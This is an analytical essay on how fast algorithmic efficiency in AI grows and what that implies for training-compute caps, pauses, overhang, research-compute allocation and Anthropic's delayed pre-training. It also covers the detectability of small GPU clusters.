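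The estimates differ partly because researchers measured different things. The 2024 study and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cover pre-training only, while the other estimates in the table include at least some post-training. Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which makes their training look more efficient. Developers may tune newer models to popular benchmarks, so their scores can rise faster than their usefulness. The 2024 study's estimate is also more uncertain than its published interval suggests, since the Epoch AI newsletter gives a range of 1.5 to 64 times a year based on updated data.

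Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which capability level researchers choose as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* illustrates this with earlier work on image recognition. Older models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods appear to have contributed little. With a hard target, older models might need an enormous amount of compute, and better methods appear to account for nearly all the progress. A statistical model can average over many targets, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) warns that this requires a lot of data and assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

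Agreement between estimates can be misleading for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures of about three or four times a year: the 2024 estimate from prediction error, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and a figure based on the falling price of using open models. Methods that reduce the cost of training a model need not reduce the cost of running it by the same amount, or vice versa.

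### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. It benefits a company trying to match last year's best model. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models for a given amount of compute, and a company trying to surpass last year's best model depends on it.

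Catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can train a smaller model on the original model's outputs, and competitors already know that the capability is achievable. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later another company matches it with 5 × 10^23, a 20-fold gain. If a factor of five came from training on the first model's answers, only the remaining factor of four would carry over to a new frontier run. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then be worth 4 × 10^25 with the old methods, instead of the 2 × 10^26 that the 20-fold gain implies.

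GPT-4 and GPT-5, released 29 months apart, allow a rough check on real models. The gap between them on Ho and colleagues' 2025 scale was equivalent to training GPT-4 with about 500 times as much compute, and at most about 6,000 times. If A had grown 60-fold a year, it would have risen about 20,000-fold over those 29 months, which is far too much even if GPT-5 used no more compute than GPT-4. GPT-5 very likely used less than ten times GPT-4's compute, so the central estimate of 500 implies that A grew at least fivefold a year. If the two training runs used equal compute, A grew about 13-fold a year. Some of that gain comes from GPT-5's longer reasoning when it answers.

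Catch-up estimates also depend on which model reached a capability level first. In MIRI's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one high level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less estimated compute. The gap reflects how much compute Grok 3 used, not a tenfold improvement in methods within a week. The trend line for that level shows required compute falling about 30,000-fold a year, and still more than 3,000-fold without Grok 3. When a commenter argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the headline result, the author removed both. The weighted average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold, which makes it the safer figure.

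Two Alibaba models provide evidence of fast catch-up that doesn't rely on a fitted line. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and costs more to run. Without post-training, the two models were very close in capability.

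Catch-up rates may also not persist at the frontier, because the easiest efficiency gains run out. Redwood Research expects that reducing the compute needed for an existing capability is easier at first than extending the frontier, but that the total possible gain is probably smaller.

### When compute and methods improve together

Estimates of frontier progress have a different weakness, which economists call an identification problem. Training runs grew while methods improved, so several explanations fit the same trend in capability.

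Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year and each tenfold increase adds 0.46 units, as estimated from the Llama 2 models, compute accounts for about 0.32 units of the annual gain. Better methods must account for the remaining 0.23, so A roughly tripled each year. If each tenfold increase adds only 0.28 units, as estimated from the Llama 3.1 models, compute accounts for about 0.20 units and A must have grown nearly 20-fold a year. Both combinations fit the frontier trend equally well.

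Comparisons within the Llama families avoid this problem, though they cover only 12 models. Comparing many companies gives more data but introduces selection bias, which *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes formally. The 2024 study used the date to measure algorithmic quality, which assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. But some companies have better methods, and this affects how much compute they choose to use.

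The resulting error can go in either direction. If companies with better methods also train on more data, a regression attributes some of the methods' benefit to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a company with better methods might take the lead without a very large run, leaving weaker competitors to use more data. The regression would then underestimate the benefit of data and overestimate algorithmic progress. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, Whitfill found that a correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality reduced the estimate to 16.5%, while a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%.

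Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that hold methods fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for the benefit of more data, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 regression. The calculated growth rate of efficiency is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the 2024 growth rate is about nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce a threefold annual gain to about 13%. Whitfill cautions that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. A rate of 13% also seems too low given the Epoch AI newsletter's comparison of GPT-3 with OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b. The newer model did much better on a broad knowledge test with the same training compute, which implies efficiency gains of two to five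 times a year.

Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or methods at random. These avoid the selection problem, but they are expensive at the scale that matters. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used at most about 10^18 FLOP per run, and the Epoch AI newsletter objects that applying the results at 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

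### Why a regulator cannot read A directly

An inspector can count FLOP during a training run but has no way to measure A directly. Estimating A requires a finished model, its test scores, its training compute and a judgement about what older methods would have achieved. Confidential company records would make the compute figures more reliable, which matters because a couple of incorrect entries in a public database pushed early versions of MIRI's estimate to about 200-fold a year. But the records would not show how a 2023 training method would perform at 2026 scale unless a company had run that experiment.

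A regulator could instead watch for a sudden change in how fast AI capabilities improve. In simulations by Ho and colleagues (2025), their method detected a doubling of that pace within two to three months when all models accelerated and the data were moderately noisy. When there was no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Even a correct alarm would not show whether larger training runs or better methods had caused the change.

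In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites a range of three to 60 times a year for algorithmic progress. To keep a fixed capability out of reach, governments would have to cut a training-compute cap by about two-thirds each year at the low end of that range, and by more than 98% at the high end. The faster rates are more relevant once some model already has the capability and others can learn from it.

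## How much a cap slows the frontier, and how the effect wears off

The argument that a cap slows the frontier runs as follows:

1. Capability rises with effective compute.
2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, E = C × A.
3. Under a cap that binds, C stops growing at the frontier.
4. Capability at the frontier then rises only as fast as A allows.

Whitfill and colleagues put the link between capability and effective compute into an equation for METR's time horizon:

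growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Each growth rate is the yearly change in a logarithm, and γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If C stops growing, the fraction of the old pace that remains is A's growth rate divided by the sum of A's and C's growth rates. Since γ cancels out, the proportional slowdown doesn't depend on how steeply capability rises with compute. This assumes that γ stays roughly constant as compute grows, as it did within the Llama and Qwen families. The equation leaves out gains from longer reasoning at inference.

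A cap binds only if developers would otherwise exceed it. OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 under a cap set at GPT-4.5's compute. OpenAI has since published the log-perplexity of its base models, which are the models after pre-training only. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If the later progress came from larger runs, a cap would have held back more of it.

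A cap also has to cover every route to a stronger model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. Without the second limit, a developer could take a model trained before the treaty and use up to 10^24 FLOP to improve it.

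The last step assumes that a cap leaves the growth of A unchanged. Barnett studied past innovations and concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow that growth dramatically. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the possibility that some improvements save more compute in larger runs, in which case developers under a cap would lose part of that benefit. Algorithmic progress could also speed up as AI systems take over research. thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks that efficiency gains already make up a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If A's growth rose from threefold to ninefold a year, the frontier under a fixed cap would move at 81% of its pre-cap pace.

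### The arithmetic of a fixed cap

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the rate in the 2024 study of prediction error. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year without a cap and threefold under a fixed one. Because capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the two rates should be compared as logarithms:

ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 0.41

Under a cap, the frontier would move at about 41% of its former pace. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and at 41% of that pace it would double about every 17 months. The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The table shows the result for several published estimates of that rate, assuming compute would grow fivefold a year without a cap.

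| Efficiency growth per year | Pace under a fixed cap | Years to a 100-fold gain in effective compute, no cap | Years to the same gain, fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 32% | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| 3× | 41% | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 6× | 53% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 10× | 59% | 1.2 | 2.0 |

If a dangerous capability requires 100 times today's effective compute, the cap delays it by more than four years at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress and by about ten months at the fastest. At any given rate, the delay is longer for more distant capabilities. If algorithmic progress is threefold per year, a capped frontier takes 2.5 years to reach the level it would have reached in one year without the cap, and 4.9 years to reach the two-year level.

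These figures assume that training compute would have kept growing fivefold a year without a cap, but in 2025 Epoch AI expected growth to slow even without regulation, because larger projects take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes two or three years and a new chip factory four or five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. OpenAI's total stock of compute was then growing about 2.2-fold a year, though companies could keep enlarging training runs faster than that for another year or two by using a bigger share of their chips for training. If growth in training compute also settled at 2.2-fold a year, effective compute would grow 6.6-fold a year without a cap. A fixed cap would then leave 58% of that pace, a smaller slowdown than the headline figure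 suggests.

The delay would be longer if algorithmic progress slowed as well. Whitfill and colleagues modelled this by treating experimental compute as the only input that limits research. In their model, halving the growth of all development compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI systems in the model reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. The model assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. It also describes a slowdown in both experiments and final runs, and a training-compute cap would not slow both.

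### Why the threshold has to fall

The frontier still advances under a fixed cap. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP can do after three years what would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. To hold capability constant, a government would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP over that time. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the same run could do what would have taken 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP, and the cap would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

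Whether the cap's effect wears off therefore depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to keep the frontier behind where it would otherwise have been, the gap widens every year that the cap binds. But a fixed cap can keep a particular capability out of reach only until better methods can produce it with the compute the cap allows.

Drafters of international proposals have expected to revise their thresholds. *Taking control* (2023) proposed one threshold above which an international body would regulate AI development and a higher one above which it would forbid it. The body would update both as techniques changed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that others also expect revisions. The proposed starting levels differ widely. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, four of which cap training runs, at levels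 from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that range equals more than six years of progress.

Lowering a cap on schedule requires a guess about A, the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. If a government cuts the cap by two-thirds a year but efficiency grows sixfold, the effective compute of the largest legal run doubles every year and is eight times higher after three years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues point to the transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. They worry that governments would have little warning of such a jump, whereas with steady progress they could see the agreement weakening. They conclude that a lasting halt must restrict research as well as the size of training runs, because limiting only one lets capability rise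 through the other.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett gives two conditions that a training threshold must meet. Advanced models must require clusters large enough for inspectors to monitor, and any model that developers can train below the threshold must be harmless. Algorithmic progress undermines both. When developers can build a dangerous model with a legal amount of compute, governments have to lower the threshold. As the compute required keeps falling, someone could train such a model on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor, and lowering the threshold again won't help unless monitoring extends to smaller clusters. Barnett expects compute-based control to become infeasible by the time a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model.

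The draft treaty would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s to operate without monitoring. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s need about four years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's limit for a training run. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed threefold each year, then after three years they could train an equally capable model in about 54 days. This assumes that the new methods work as well on such a small cluster and that the model fits in its memory.

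Clusters also get harder to find as they shrink. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 27,000 H100s about three months at the same utilisation, and a run of 3.7 × 10^24 takes 1,000 H100s just as long. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can mostly detect facilities of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is hiding them, because the cooling equipment is distinctive. At 1,000 H100s the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure rests on one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Tracking newly made chips and supervising known data centres remain workable at lower thresholds, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first at hidden facilities.

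Governments would also have to lower the threshold before a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and no one can yet prove to a rival government that every copy of a model has been deleted. He rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Since nobody knows in advance what a training run of a given size will produce, he recommends that governments act early.

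### Overhang

While a cap is in force, companies may keep buying chips that they cannot combine into a larger training run. If the cap ends suddenly, they can use all those chips in one run. This potential jump in training compute is called an overhang, and AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from the GPT-4 era, measures it in orders of magnitude. If affordable compute grows fivefold a year during three years of a fixed cap, developers could then run a training job 125 times the legal limit, an overhang of about two orders of magnitude.

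How much that matters depends on what happens when the restriction ends. In one simplified model, developers catch up with where they would have been, and most of the delay disappears. In another, they resume their old rate of progress from where they stopped, and the delay is permanent. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two. A complete catch-up is unlikely, partly because developers learn from each large run how to carry out the next. A company that jumps straight to 10^28 FLOP would probably get less from it than one that had completed a run of 10^27 a year earlier. A restricted company would also have had less of the revenue, investment, staff and useful data that better models bring in. If a cap stays in place and nobody can evade it, an overhang doesn't speed up progress.

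Even so, an overhang can make a cap harder to maintain. felipecalerof argues that the temptation to break the limit grows with the capability a violator would gain. Exceeding the limit also becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it.

The overhang may grow more slowly than the simple calculation implies. A restriction lasting several years would reduce demand for AI chips, which would also slow hardware progress, because chipmakers improve their products partly through high-volume production. A six-month pause is too short to have this effect. If companies are already short of chips for research and for serving users, they would also have fewer idle chips when the cap ended. If progress slowed naturally as developers approached physical limits or ran out of good ideas, a government could keep the restriction until little overhang remained. felipecalerof is not confident in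 any of these effects, because they depend on how chip demand and data-centre investment respond.

### Pauses and rising caps compared

The case against a short pause depends on when the extra time arrives. felipecalerof describes a "critical window", a range of capability close enough to the dangerous level for preparation to be especially useful. Researchers could then experiment on systems similar to the ones they fear, with more help from AI. For unemployment, the window might open when job losses are just beginning and political support for a response is strongest. The aim is to spend as long as possible in this range, provided that people use the time, because staying there also gives thieves longer to steal a powerful model.

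To compare the options, suppose the window runs from 100 to 10,000 times today's effective compute. As before, affordable training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold. Each rule starts at today's largest run.

| Rule | Annual growth in effective compute | Years until the window opens | Years inside it | Largest affordable run, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
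| No limit | 15× | 1.7 | 1.7 | No limit applies |
| Six-month pause in larger runs, starting now | 15× after the pause | 1.7 to 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.2× when the pause ends |
| Cap that doubles every year | 6× | 2.6 | 2.6 | 16× after three years |
| Fixed cap | 3× | 4.2 | 4.2 | 125× after three years |
| Cap cut by two-thirds every year | None | Never | None | About 3,400× after three years |

The six-month pause doesn't lengthen the window. If developers catch up fully, it doesn't delay the window either. If they only resume their old pace, the window opens three and a half months later rather than six, because methods kept improving during the pause. A stricter pause that banned more capable models regardless of their compute could delay the window by the full six months, but the window would still be no longer.

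A badly timed pause could even reduce the time spent in the window. If the pause ended just as a 20-month window opened, and companies immediately made up the lost growth in compute, they would skip about three and a half months of the window. felipecalerof expects this loss to be larger after a longer or stricter pause, and smaller if the window is far enough away for the overhang to run out first.

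A cap that rises slowly avoids this problem if it stays in force throughout the window. In the example, doubling the cap each year adds about ten months inside the window, and the overhang is an eighth as large as under a fixed cap. A fixed cap adds more time but is harder to sustain. AI Impacts also prefers a gradually rising cap to one that expires. felipecalerof would adjust the rate as evidence about the risks accumulates, which matters because nobody can be sure where the window begins.

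A pause adds time where it's useful if it falls inside the window, and felipecalerof accepts that stopping completely could be right if harm arrives abruptly at some level of capability, if no warning signs precede that level, or if slower progress would not leave enough time to prepare. A falling cap suits the same circumstances, but it accumulates by far the largest overhang, so it makes sense only if governments expect to enforce it for as long as the danger lasts.

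### Whom a cap slows

A cap first limits the company with the largest training runs. A competitor using a tenth of the permitted compute can keep scaling up its training runs, and at fivefold growth a year it reaches the cap in about 17 months. After that, the leader can no longer stay ahead by using more training compute.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given capability, and the "performance effect" lets every developer get more from the same investment. Without a cap, the largest investor reaches a new capability first, and by the time a smaller one reaches it, the leader has moved further ahead. Under a cap, the leader still benefits from better methods but cannot add compute. Followers benefit from better methods and can also add compute until they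 reach the cap, and cheaper hardware lowers the price of reaching it.

The leader could keep an advantage through methods it doesn't share, which might encourage it to put more effort into algorithms. AI Impacts doubted that laboratories would make much extra algorithmic progress, partly because they had no reason to neglect it before the cap. That judgement predates AI agents that can carry out research. AI Impacts also regards the loss of the leader's advantage as a drawback in itself, because more companies would then be competing at the frontier. The leader might recover its position if it can quickly return to its old path when the cap ends, but not if it merely resumes its old pace.

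Countries outside the cap gain in the same way. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expected the next country to catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. AI Impacts warned that a strict national cap might also drive companies abroad, though it was unsure whether American companies could escape American rules by moving. felipecalerof thinks a slowdown could still work either under an international agreement or with an American lead wide enough for the United States to slow down alone.

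## Where algorithmic improvements are made: research compute and the final run

Under a fixed cap, the frontier advances only as fast as methods improve. Most of that improvement comes from experiments inside AI companies before the final training run, though felipecalerof makes an exception for smaller innovations from outside the companies, such as FlashAttention. A cap on single runs restricts almost none of the companies' experiments.

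### From an idea to the final run

Suppose a researcher thinks a new optimiser would make training more efficient. The company plans a final run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs too much to risk on an untested idea, so the researcher first tests it in small training runs. The steps below are common practice, but the numbers are hypothetical.

The researcher first trains small models with the old optimiser and the new one. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 40 minutes on one H100 at 50% utilisation. Each optimiser needs several runs because its settings need tuning and the loss varies slightly with the random starting point.

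Suppose the new optimiser lowers the loss by 2%. In Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so the old optimiser would need (1/0.98)^20 ≈ 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The new optimiser is therefore 1.5 times as efficient at this size.

The researcher next repeats the comparison at about 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP. If the new optimiser is 1.5 times as efficient at every size, it will probably be about 1.5 times as efficient in the final run. But if the figure drops by 0.1 with each tenfold increase in compute, the advantage would be gone by 10^23 FLOP, and the new optimiser would make the final run worse. An advantage that grows with compute would be larger in the final run than in any of the experiments.

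Extending the trend to 10^26 FLOP takes almost no compute, but it means predicting across five orders of magnitude. The company therefore checks the prediction in a larger trial, say at 10^24 FLOP. It can include other promising changes in the same trial, because the gains from separate improvements often overlap when combined. If the trial matches the prediction, the company adopts the new optimiser for the final run. That run shows how well the method works at full size, which helps the company plan the next model.

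The table shows what happens if a government sets a cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the size of the planned run.

| Step | Number of runs | FLOP per run | Total FLOP | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 20 | 10^18 | 2 × 10^19 | None |
| Comparison at larger sizes | 10 at each size | 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^22 | None |
| Extrapolation | 0 | 0 | Negligible | Slightly shorter distance to predict |
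| Larger trial | 2 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | None |
| Final run | 1 | 10^26 | 10^26 | Half the size |

Taking one idea through every step before the final run uses about 2% as much compute as the run itself, almost all of it in the larger trial. A company whose research compute was nine times that of its final run could do this for about 450 ideas. In practice it would drop most ideas early and also use compute on failed runs, synthetic data and AI agents.

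The cap would have to fall another fiftyfold, to below 10^24 FLOP, before it prohibited the larger trial. By then the final run would be so small that a developer could prepare for it with a much smaller trial. The main exception is a method that helps only in very large runs, because a developer under a cap might never discover it.

Post-training experiments differ because they can all start from the same finished base model. A cap might count all the compute behind each resulting model, including the base. Under a cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that used the full amount on its base model would have no compute left for experiments on it. If it used 4 × 10^25 FLOP on the base model instead, it could add up to 10^25 FLOP in each experiment. A hundred experiments of that size would use 10^27 FLOP in total, 20 times the cap, while each resulting model stayed within it.

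### How developers divide their compute

The estimate that final runs take 10% of development compute is based on one laboratory's figures for a single year, with some support from the financial disclosures of Chinese AI companies, which operate at a smaller scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on development compute in 2024. By that ratio, about $500 million went to final runs and $4.5 billion to research. felipecalerof cautions that the ratio may change.

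Newer figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the filing to estimate how Anthropic divides its compute spending.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
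| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the cost of serving users. It grew from about half of the total to two-thirds. felipecalerof suggests a similar subtraction as a rough check on how much compute a company uses for development. The remainder is too broad to be a precise measure because it also includes Anthropic employees' use of Claude for work unrelated to AI research.

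These figures don't show whether the 10% estimate is right, because final runs and research share a row. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic pools its chips for every kind of work and has not explained how it allocates them. Spending is also only a rough guide to the number of operations, because Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and a dollar may buy more operations on one than on another.

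The last row still shows that Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold in a year, while its spending on serving paying customers rose 2.3-fold. A cap on single training runs would limit only the largest jobs in the faster-growing category.

### What happens to the compute a cap frees

If a company uses 100 units of development compute a year, 10 for the final run and 90 for research, a cap that halves the final run frees 5 units. Moving them all to experiments would raise research compute, the main input to algorithmic progress, from 90 to 95 units, or by 5.6%.

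This increase depends on the 10% estimate. If the final run takes a share s of development compute, halving that share raises research compute by a fraction (s/2) / (1 − s).

| Final run's share | Research compute before the cap | Research compute after the cap | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 97.5 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 90 | 95 | 5.6% |
| 20% | 80 | 90 | 12.5% |
| 40% | 60 | 80 | 33.3% |

The rules for counting compute also affect the result. Suppose the company spends 10 of its 90 research units on generating private synthetic data for the model. Under the European Commission's method, the regulated total would be 20 units instead of 10. A cap that halved this total would free 10 units and raise the remaining research compute from 80 to 90, an increase of 12.5%.

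At a 10% share, the extra research does little to make up for the smaller run. If efficiency grows threefold a year, better methods recover the lost factor of two in about 7.6 months. The extra research shortens this by about 12 days, even on the generous assumption that the logarithm of the yearly growth factor rises in proportion to research compute.

A company might use the freed compute to serve customers instead of doing research. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic told investors that customer demand for its models consistently exceeds the compute available. Serving more customers would add nothing directly to research, but the revenue could pay for more research chips later.

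Growth in the total budget adds much more research compute than a cap frees. Suppose development compute grows fivefold in the next year, from 100 units to 500, while a fixed cap holds the final run at 10. Research then gets 490 units. Without the cap, and with the same 10% share for the final run, it would get 450. So the cap adds less than 9% to research compute, while ordinary growth multiplies it by five. Even if the company stopped doing final runs and put everything into research, research compute would be only 11% higher than without the cap.

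The cap could also slow that budget's growth, because a company with weaker models may have less revenue and investment to spend on research. The 100-unit example leaves this out because it covers only how one year's compute is divided.

### Two companies under the same cap

Two hypothetical companies each plan a final run of 10^26 FLOP. The larger company also has 9 × 10^26 FLOP a year for research, and the smaller has 9 × 10^25. A government then sets a training-compute cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and both companies train models exactly at the limit.

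An inspector who checks only the size of these runs will find no difference between the companies. But the larger company can test about ten times as many ideas at each size, or the same number in experiments ten times as large. Larger experiments require less extrapolation to the final run. The larger company can also tolerate more failed trials.

Suppose the larger company's methods become four times as efficient each year, while the smaller company's become twice as efficient. If they started equal, the larger company's run would have four times the effective compute of the smaller company's after two years and eight times after three, even though both runs would still count as 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

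These rates are only illustrative, since ten times the research compute might produce much less than twice the yearly gain. The smaller company can also learn from its rival. As felipecalerof notes, companies benefit from published research and from methods that spread between frontier laboratories. The gap may stay small if the larger company publishes quickly or its researchers change jobs often, but secrecy would widen it.

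The cap also raises the two companies' research budgets by different proportions. Halving the final run frees 5 × 10^25 FLOP at each company. This raises research compute by 5.6% at the larger company and by 56% at the smaller one, from 9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The larger company's advantage in research compute falls from tenfold to just under sevenfold. A cap could therefore help a company that had put most of its compute into its final run catch up in research, if it can find enough useful experiments to run.

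### Anthropic's delayed pre-training

In late 2026 Anthropic postponed a large training run while smaller-scale research continued. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that the industry should slow down enough to proceed safely. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The main reasons were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

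The essay appeared on 30 November, but Anthropic had already told investors about a delay. In October, the Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported that the company had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the filing as describing a delay of "more than a month" and treats the two announcements as referring to the same event.

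The delay applied to pre-training, not to all of Anthropic's research. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in the essay's notes that smaller-scale research continued and would offset some, but by no means all, of the delay.

At the growth rates in the earlier examples, algorithmic efficiency triples and training compute grows fivefold each year. A run of unchanged size that started six weeks late would then have about 14% more effective compute. If training compute had also kept growing, effective compute would have risen by 37%. Better methods would therefore recover about two-fifths of the lost progress, measured in logarithms.

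Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, into alignment, security and related work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). It planned to move more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities team leads. Capabilities research would presumably slow as they left, even if plenty of chips were available.

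WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. This waiting period directly restricts part of the research process, which a training-compute cap does not do.

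A delay also affects the division of compute differently from a cap. Suppose a company has 100 units of development compute a year, spread evenly, and its final run uses 10 of them over three months. The run takes 40% of the compute available in those months, leaving 15 units for research. A cap that halves the run permanently frees 5 units. Postponing the run instead lets the company use all 25 units for research in those months, an increase of two-thirds, but leaves 10 fewer units for research when the run takes place. The yearly total for research doesn't change unless the delay pushes part of the run into the next year.

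Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying pre-training. techtrenches.dev points out that they never saw the original November start date and won't see the day pre-training begins, but it argues that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the delay on post-training anyway. If so, the delay set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. To find out, an inspector would need the original training schedule and records of what the chips ran during the delay.

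## Whether improvements can be found without large runs

Some improvements in method may appear, or help, only in very large training runs. If most of the important ones are like that, a cap on the size of runs would also hold back algorithmic progress, and the thousands of small experiments it permits would achieve little. This is the strongest objection to the claim that algorithmic progress can keep raising capability under a cap.

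### Savings that grow with the run

Suppose an old method needs C operations to reach a certain loss, and a new method needs C / f(C) to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses the function f(C) to describe the new method's saving. If f(C) is 2 at every size, the new method always halves the compute needed. In a *scale-dependent improvement*, f(C) changes with the size of the run, and in the cases that matter here it grows as runs get larger.

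The change from the LSTM to the transformer is the main measured example. The paper trained small models of both designs and fitted a curve to each. Above a floor of 1.9 that neither design can get below, the fitted losses are:

LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093

The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. These formulas give the following figures.

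| Compute for the LSTM (FLOP) | LSTM loss above the floor | Transformer loss above the floor, same compute | Compute the transformer needs to match the LSTM | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.36 | 2.80 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7× |
| 10^18 | 2.47 | 1.83 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26× |
| 10^20 | 1.81 | 1.19 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 93× |
| 10^22 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 340× |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the range of the experiments.

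Some scale-dependent improvements are smaller. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a new architecture with an exponent of 0.1168, against 0.1113 for the standard version. At those values, the compute saving grows by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas it nearly doubles in the change from LSTM to transformer.

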